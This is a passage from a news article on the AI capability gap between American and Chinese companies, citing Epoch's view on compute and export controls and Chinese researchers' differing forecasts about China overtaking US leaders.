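Epoch suspects that the lag has stayed fairly constant because the difference in total computing power has too. It thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and China's difficulty making chips. American companies could also pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

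Most of the Chinese researchers who spoke alongside Lin were no more hopeful, putting the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to how quickly China had come to lead in electric cars.
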